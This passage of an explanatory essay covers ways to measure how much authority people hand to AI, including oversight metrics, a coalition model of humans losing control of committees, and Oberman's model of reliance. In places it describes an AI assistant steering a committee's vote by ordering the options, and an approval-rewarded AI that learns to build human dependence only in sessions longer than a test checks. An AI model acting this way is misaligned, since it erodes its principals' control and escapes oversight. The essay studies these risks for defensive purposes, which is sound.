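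*When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which AI agents did nearly all the work, measured in hours, but humans chose the goal. Anthropic gave the agents the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Over 800 combined hours, the agents proposed ideas, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Humans chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, which Anthropic calls the only meaningful role they played.

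Companies may next let AI choose the direction of research. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which next step was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic chose these moments because the humans had done badly, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. The test also measures Claude's ability to choose a next step rather than how much authority anyone has given it to do so.

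### Two programmes for measuring more

Chan and colleagues and Pistillo and colleagues have each proposed a broader set of measures for AI companies. Neither relies on a single figure.

Chan and colleagues sort their 14 metrics by whether they track how far AI has automated research, how fast AI is progressing, or how well people oversee the process. Their central idea for oversight is a gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

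It is useful to measure both the oversight needed and the oversight done because either can change. More reliable AI reduces the oversight needed, while faster AI increases it, because there are more results to check and each decision may have larger consequences. If Dana wants 97% of her shop's decisions to end up right, she would need to review about 485 a month. She reviews 40, so the gap is about 445.

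They recommend that companies start with three metrics for oversight that seem fairly easy to collect:

- a survey of how staff use AI in high-stakes decisions;
- a record of how researchers spend their time;
- lists of what AI may do without approval.

Time records complement the survey because they depend less on people knowing how much they rely on AI. If a team's agents produce three times as much code as last year and the team still spends ten hours a week checking it, each piece of code gets on average a third of the checking time it did before, however careful the staff say they are. Outside groups could help by building time-tracking software and designing the surveys.

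Other metrics take more work. Companies could check how many errors got through review in past projects, or record incidents in which AI systems undermined their instructions. Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics are most useful together. For example, staff using AI for more high-stakes decisions may be harmless, but it is a serious concern if defects in the AI's work are also rising. Because some of the data is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

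Pistillo and colleagues focus on review and decision-making because they think companies have nearly finished handing over the work itself to AI. They want a US government body to turn their measures into a reporting standard.

| Function | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Review: accuracy | The share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers |
| Review: speed | The time from an agent's action to the moment when people have fixed the problem |
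| Direction-setting: autonomy | Automation levels for each type of task, with a warning for any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| Direction-setting: resources | The computing power, training runs and tests that agents can use at their own discretion |
| Authorisation: limits | Which major decisions the company will never delegate, and every case in which an AI made one anyway |
| Authorisation: judgement | The share of planted bad proposals that the people in charge reject |

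The warning in the third row describes a weakness of Anthropic's 26%. Suppose a company has ten lines of research, each made up of ten tasks, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If those 26 are spread evenly, AI leads two or three tasks in each line, and people are closely involved in every line. If they are concentrated, AI could lead every task in two lines and six tasks in a third. People would then only supervise two of the lines, but the company would report 26% in both cases. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, but an aggregate share alone wouldn't show this difference.

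Review speed deserves more attention, because people can undo a decision only if they catch it in time. Pistillo and colleagues add up the delays from the agent's action to the software's flag, from the flag to a human's review, and from the review to the fix. Anthropic reports that its human reviews almost always happen within a week. That may be soon enough for some kinds of decision and too late for others, so companies would ideally report the delay separately for each kind.

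### One principal across several products

None of these measurements gives the total decision authority that one principal has handed to AI. The February study can't link API requests to each other or to a person. Its Claude Code figures cover one product and compare accounts with different numbers of sessions. The 400,000 sessions in the expertise study came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, so the study can show how a typical session changed between October and April but not how any particular person's habits changed. The automation levels follow one principal over time, but they cover only Anthropic's research and development, not its hiring, spending or contracts.

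A single provider can't fill the gap, because people delegate to AI from several companies. Suppose Claude handles Dana's replies, her shop software sets prices with another company's model, and her accounting program decides which invoices to pay. Each company would see a modest amount of delegation. If she moved the replies to a different provider in April, Anthropic's records would show her taking back 900 decisions a month and the new provider's would show her handing over 900, even though her total hadn't changed.

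The permissions Dana has given are scattered in the same way. Each company knows what its own agent may do, but if two agents can pay from the same bank account, neither company knows how much the other's agent could spend. Only Dana has access to all three sets of records, and each company would probably count decisions differently.

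## Can one number stand for the total?

Even if Dana collected the records from all her providers and counted every decision the same way, she would still have several figures for a single month.

| Measure | Dana's month | Question behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Count share | 96.9% | How many of the shop's decisions did the AI settle? |
| Stakes-weighted share | 13.3% | How much of the money at stake depended on the AI's decisions? |
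| Reversibility-weighted share | 8.0% | How much of the money that nobody could get back depended on them? |
| Either weighted share, with the unread contract credited to the AI | about 52% | How much did the AI control, whoever signed? |
| Use of reach | 20% | How much of its spending power did the AI use? |
| Override rate over all the AI's decisions | 0.2% | How often did Dana reverse the AI? |

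The figures are percentages of different things, so they don't contradict each other, and their average isn't a percentage of any one thing. That average is 27.7% if we leave out the 52%, which repeats two other rows under a different assumption.

The average can also move the wrong way. If Dana caps the AI's payments at 15,000 euros a month, its use of reach rises from 20% to 80% and the average rises to 39.7%, although she has reduced its power. If she stops checking the AI altogether, the override rate drops to zero and the average falls slightly, although she now has less control. Using 100% minus the override rate would raise the average to 47.6%, but a low override rate would then count as more delegation even if Dana agreed with the AI.

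### Who can force a decision?

Moon and Boudreaux's model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide together, instead of adding up decisions. In this theory, a coalition is any group of members. It is decisive if whatever all its members want becomes the outcome, even when everyone else objects. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

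The model has three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which of the possible groups can force an outcome;
- minimal coalition size, meaning how many members it takes;
- the composition of minimal coalitions, meaning how many of those members are humans and how many are AIs.

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can force a decision. There are 10 ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has 10 minimal coalitions. Suppose AIs take over the seats one at a time. The last column assumes that the AIs always vote alike and that each human votes at random.

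| Seats held by AIs | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI | Votes won by the AIs' side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 88% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 100% |

Each step gives one more seat to an AI, but the consequences differ. With two AIs on the committee, three humans who agree can still outvote them. With three, the AIs can decide everything, and the humans can no longer decide anything by themselves. A single AI is on the winning side 69% of the time, but so is any member when the others vote at random.

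No single metric is enough here. Minimal coalition size stays at three throughout, even as the humans lose control. The number of all-human coalitions falls most at the first step, from 10 to 4, when the humans have lost little, and least at the step where they lose control. The important threshold for that number is zero. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues made finding such thresholds a research priority.

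The threshold also depends on the voting rule. If the same committee needed four votes out of five, the humans would lose the power to act alone when the second AI joined, but the AIs wouldn't gain it until they held four seats. With two or three AIs on the committee, each side could block the other.

### Three ways to lose control, and an end state

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. The first two would show up in the committee's membership:

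- **Human disenfranchisement** leaves fewer humans in deciding roles. If the committee shrinks from five humans to three, two people can decide what used to take three.
- **AI enfranchisement** gives AIs a share of the decision-making power. If two AIs join the five humans, a majority is four out of seven, so humans who want to decide without the AIs need four of their five members to agree, up from three.
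- **AI agenda control** means that AIs shape which options reach the humans.

Agenda control can work even when every member is human and sees every option. Suppose the committee is choosing a city for its new office. Two members prefer Lyon, then Turin, then Ghent. Two prefer Turin, then Ghent, then Lyon, and one prefers Ghent, then Lyon, then Turin. Lyon beats Turin by 3 votes to 2, Turin beats Ghent by 4 to 1, and Ghent beats Lyon by 3 to 2. If an AI assistant schedules Lyon against Turin first and the winner against Ghent second, Ghent wins. Lyon wins if the assistant starts with Turin against Ghent, and Turin wins if it starts with Lyon against Ghent.

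So as long as the members vote for what they prefer, the assistant can choose the city by choosing the order of the votes, even though all 10 minimal coalitions still consist entirely of humans. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved, far more generally, that when options differ along several dimensions, a suitable sequence of majority votes can usually lead to any outcome. A count of coalitions based on the committee's rules would miss this, which is presumably why Moon and Boudreaux also want benchmarks for when AIs shape the alternatives that people see.

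In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee with three AIs hasn't formally reached it, because two humans and one AI could still outvote the other two AIs. But if the three AIs are copies of one AI system and always vote alike, that will never happen, and in practice the three AIs decide everything.

Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why people might not recover from the end state. The AIs would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AIs from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons concern the future, whereas the coalitions describe who can decide now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) measures the two separately, with one number from 0 to 1 for people's effective influence and another for the probability that they lose it permanently. A company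 whose shareholders can dismiss the AI committee members next spring would score low on influence now but should have a good chance of recovering it.

### Where the coalition model fits badly

Boudreaux says the model is about collective agency, and it fits a shop with one owner less well. Dana can overrule her AI on anything, so formally she is a coalition of one that is decisive for all choices, as she was before she had an AI. Having one coalition decide everything is therefore harmless in her case, and only who belongs to it matters. If we go by what happens in practice, the AI decides the replies and Dana decides at least one of the contracts, so we again have to weigh replies against contracts.

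The model also treats all decisions alike. The committee has the same 10 minimal coalitions whether it is choosing biscuits or approving a merger. Moon and Boudreaux partly deal with this by proposing minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes domains, such as democratic governance, military uses and critical infrastructure. A committee could calculate its coalitions separately for major and minor matters. Someone would still have to sort matters into the two groups, but that is easier than giving each one a weight.

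The hardest problem is knowing whose judgment decides the outcome. In the coin-flip experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the analysts chose the agent's side on 86% of the analytical decisions, although the agent had no vote. Suppose five human committee members each consult the same AI before voting and side with it 86% of the time, independently of each other. The majority would then side with the AI on about 98% of votes, compared with 88% for a committee of two AIs and three humans who vote at random, even though the all-human committee's membership list would include no AIs.

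Real committee members argue with each other, and the experiment deliberately used two defensible options, so 98% is probably too high for most committees. But asking the members might not reveal the AI's influence, since more than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A committee would learn more if its members wrote down how they meant to vote before consulting the AI. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

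RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Such an audit could test how strongly a model steers the people who consult it, but it couldn't establish how many committees consult the model or what they decide.

### An index, a profile or a trend

A composite index is the most direct way to get one number. Its designer chooses the measures, gives each a weight, publishes the weights and adds up the weighted results. Emil, also invented, runs a shop where the AI settles 40% of decisions by count and 45% by stakes. Dana's figures are 96.9% and 13.3%.

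| Weight on count share | Weight on stakes-weighted share | Dana's index | Emil's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55.1% | 42.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 30.0% | 44.0% |

Dana has delegated more in the first row, and Emil in the second. The order flips when the weight on the count share is about 36%. Publishing the weights lets readers see this and try other weights, but it gives them no reason to prefer one row to the other.

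Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies the power of a person who takes advice from an AI and explains when single-number measures of that power can be relied on to agree. A wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one can each do things the other can't, so to rank them we have to decide how much money and mobility matter. But if one person can bring about every future the other can, and more, every reasonable measure will rank that person at least as high.

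Likewise, if a third shop owner's AI settles 98% of decisions by count and 60% by stakes, he is ahead of Dana and Emil on both measures, and any index with positive weights will put him first. An index adds a ranking only where the measures disagree, and there the ranking depends on the weights.

Arrow's theorem limits how well we can avoid weights by ranking the owners on each measure and merging the rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, no procedure for merging rankings can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except in the very simplest cases. One condition is that the order of two options shouldn't depend on a third. If three measures ranked three owners the way the committee members ranked the cities, each owner would rank above one rival and below the other on a majority of the measures. The theorem doesn't apply if we use the sizes of the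 figures as well as their order, but then we need weights again.

A profile keeps the measures separate. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, rates human agency separately from how critical the task is and the amount of friction. The agency rating has five levels, from the AI handling the task alone to the AI being unable to function without continuous human involvement, plus a "not applicable" option for the classifier.

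Even this single row mixes several things. "Minimal human input" is defined by what the AI needs to perform best, and "equal partnership" requires the human and the AI to do better together than either would alone. Neither definition depends on who made the decisions. If Dana's AI needs nothing from her to draft a contract but she rewrites every clause because she wants to, a classifier could reasonably choose any of several levels.

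Dana's profile might list the AI's share of each kind of decision, how many of the 20 largest decisions it settled, its reach in euros, her review rate, and the share of planted flaws she catches. She could set a limit for each row, such as no contracts settled by the AI and no more than 15,000 euros of reach. Each limit would apply whatever the other rows showed. But anyone with a reason to look good can quote the most flattering row of a profile. And when some rows rise and others fall, the profile doesn't show whether Dana has delegated more overall.

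The third design, a trend, tracks one fixed measure for one principal over time. Boudreaux thinks the trajectory matters most. A trend also avoids comparing Dana with Emil, whose shop may keep its records differently.

But the mix of decisions can change from month to month. If no contracts come up next month and everything else stays the same, the AI will settle 13,800 of 23,800 euros, and its stakes-weighted share will jump from 13.3% to 58.0% without Dana having handed over anything. Statisticians who track prices deal with a similar problem by pricing the same basket of goods each time. Dana can treat her first month as the basket, work out the AI's share of each kind of decision in later months, and apply those shares to the first month's stakes:

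fixed-basket share = sum of (the AI's share of each kind this month × stakes of that kind in the first month) ÷ total stakes in the first month

In the month without contracts, she would carry over the last known share for contracts, which is zero, and the result would stay at 13.3%. If the AI later settled all the refunds and 12 of the 18 stock orders, the result would rise to 17.1%. If the AI started setting prices, which the basket doesn't include, she would need a new basket. She should then calculate one month with both baskets to see how much of any jump comes from the change of basket.

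For a single person or organisation, the best single number seems to be a trend measured over a fixed basket of decisions, as long as they read it alongside a profile of the separate measures. The choice of weights still affects the result, but the weights can't change without their noticing.

### When the measure becomes a target

Principals who measure only for their own benefit have little reason to cheat, but they gain one if a regulator, an insurer or a head office sets a target. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to meet a target based on it.

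Suppose an insurer requires Dana to override at least 5% of her AI's decisions. She has overridden 2 of 969 and needs to reach 49. So she opens 47 replies before they go out and changes "Kind regards" to "Best wishes". Her override rate is now 5.1%, but the AI has as much authority as before.

If the insurer instead caps the AI's count share at 90%, she can get under the cap by telling the AI to send its replies in batches of 10 and recording each batch as one decision. The AI's recorded decisions fall from 969 to 159, the total falls to 190, and the count share falls from 96.9% to 83.7%.

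A cap on the stakes-weighted share is even easier to get round. If the AI proposes the nine stock orders it used to place, and Dana approves them all with one click, the AI's share drops from 13.3% to 4.6%.

A minimum level of human participation has the same weakness. On the committee with three AIs and two humans, requiring at least one human vote for every decision would rule out the all-AI coalition. The other nine coalitions would remain, and one human who always votes with the AIs would satisfy the rule every time.

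Auditing a random sample makes these tricks harder. An auditor could draw 10 of Dana's 49 overrides and look at what changed. Because only two of the 49 are real, at least eight of the 10 would be cosmetic. Bundling is harder to catch from a list that Dana wrote, so the auditor should sample records she doesn't control, such as the mail server's log or the bank statement.

The sampling method also matters. If the auditor picks 20 of the month's 1,000 decisions at random, she has only a 2% chance of picking the contract that Dana signed unread. Financial auditors often sample individual units of money instead, so that larger items are more likely to come up. The contract accounts for 40,000 of the 103,800 euros at stake, so if the auditor picks 20 euros at random and checks the decision behind each one, she is almost certain to reach it. She could then ask Dana what the contract says.

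This method has the opposite blind spot, because it would rarely reach a two-euro reply that leaked a customer's address. An auditor could use both methods, and could also compare measures that the same trick would affect differently. For example, token overrides would raise Dana's override rate but wouldn't help her catch planted flaws.

### Adding up over time

To get a figure for a longer period, Dana should add the amounts before dividing. The AI's share was 13.3% in the month with contracts and 58.0% in the month without them. The average of the two shares is 35.6%, but over the two months the AI settled 27,600 of 127,600 euros, which is 21.6%. The average is higher because it gives the small month as much weight as the large one.

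A yearly total can still hide whether the AI's share is rising or falling. If the stakes were the same every month, a share that rose steadily from 0% to 40% and one that fell steadily from 40% to 0% would both average about 20% over the year. Anyone who reports a yearly figure should therefore also give the figure for the latest month.

Reach can't be added up over time. An AI that could spend 60,000 euros in March and the same 60,000 in April had a reach of 60,000 euros over the two months, unless Dana topped up the account. The highest reach during the period, with the date it occurred, is more useful than a sum.

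Past decisions raise a further problem, because some keep binding the principal after the month in which the AI made them. Suppose both of Dana's contracts run for 20 months and the part that she couldn't recover, 32,000 euros each, shrinks evenly to zero over that time. The day after signing, she cancels all the AI's permissions. Its share of her decisions is then zero every month. Yet ten months later, each contract still ties up 16,000 euros, and she signed one of them because the AI recommended it. We can measure this with a stock of commitments:

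binding share = unrecoverable commitments still in force from the AI's decisions ÷ all unrecoverable commitments still in force

If we credit the unread contract to the AI and count only contracts, the binding share will stay at 50% until Dana signs something new or the contracts end.

A commitment could leave the AI's side of this sum by expiring, or by Dana reconsidering it and making it her own. The second case is hard to judge, because if she reads the contract and decides to keep it, she may be doing so only because leaving would cost 16,000 euros. A fairer test is whether she would sign it again today if she could leave for free. The sum also leaves out commitments without a price. If the AI's orders led two suppliers to close her account, she is bound by that too, although no contract records it.

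The principal's own habits can also outlast the decisions that formed them. Oberman models this with a number, ε, for the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. In each round, it changes as follows:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In his example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

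Suppose Dana's η is 0.1 a month and her δ is 0.02. Starting from no reliance, she follows the AI on 10% of matters after one month and 65% after a year. If the AI's messages then stop building reliance, she still follows it on 51% of matters a year later. These rates are invented, but they show why a single check in the first month would miss most of the effect.

Oberman proves a stronger result about such checks. In one of his examples, an AI rewarded for approval in each round gains nothing from making the person rely on it in sessions of 15 rounds, but in sessions of 16 rounds its best strategy is to do so. A test that stopped at 15 rounds would therefore find nothing wrong. He also finds that an externally imposed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose, and that resetting the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure restores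 control the person has already lost through the AI's advice.

The model is purely theoretical, and Oberman acknowledges several simplifications. The person either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway, so the model leaves out someone who uses the advice to form a better plan of her own. A single ε also can't represent a person who follows the AI on refunds but not on suppliers. The model also assumes that she could always go back to deciding as well as she did at the start, although people who stop practising a skill tend to lose it.
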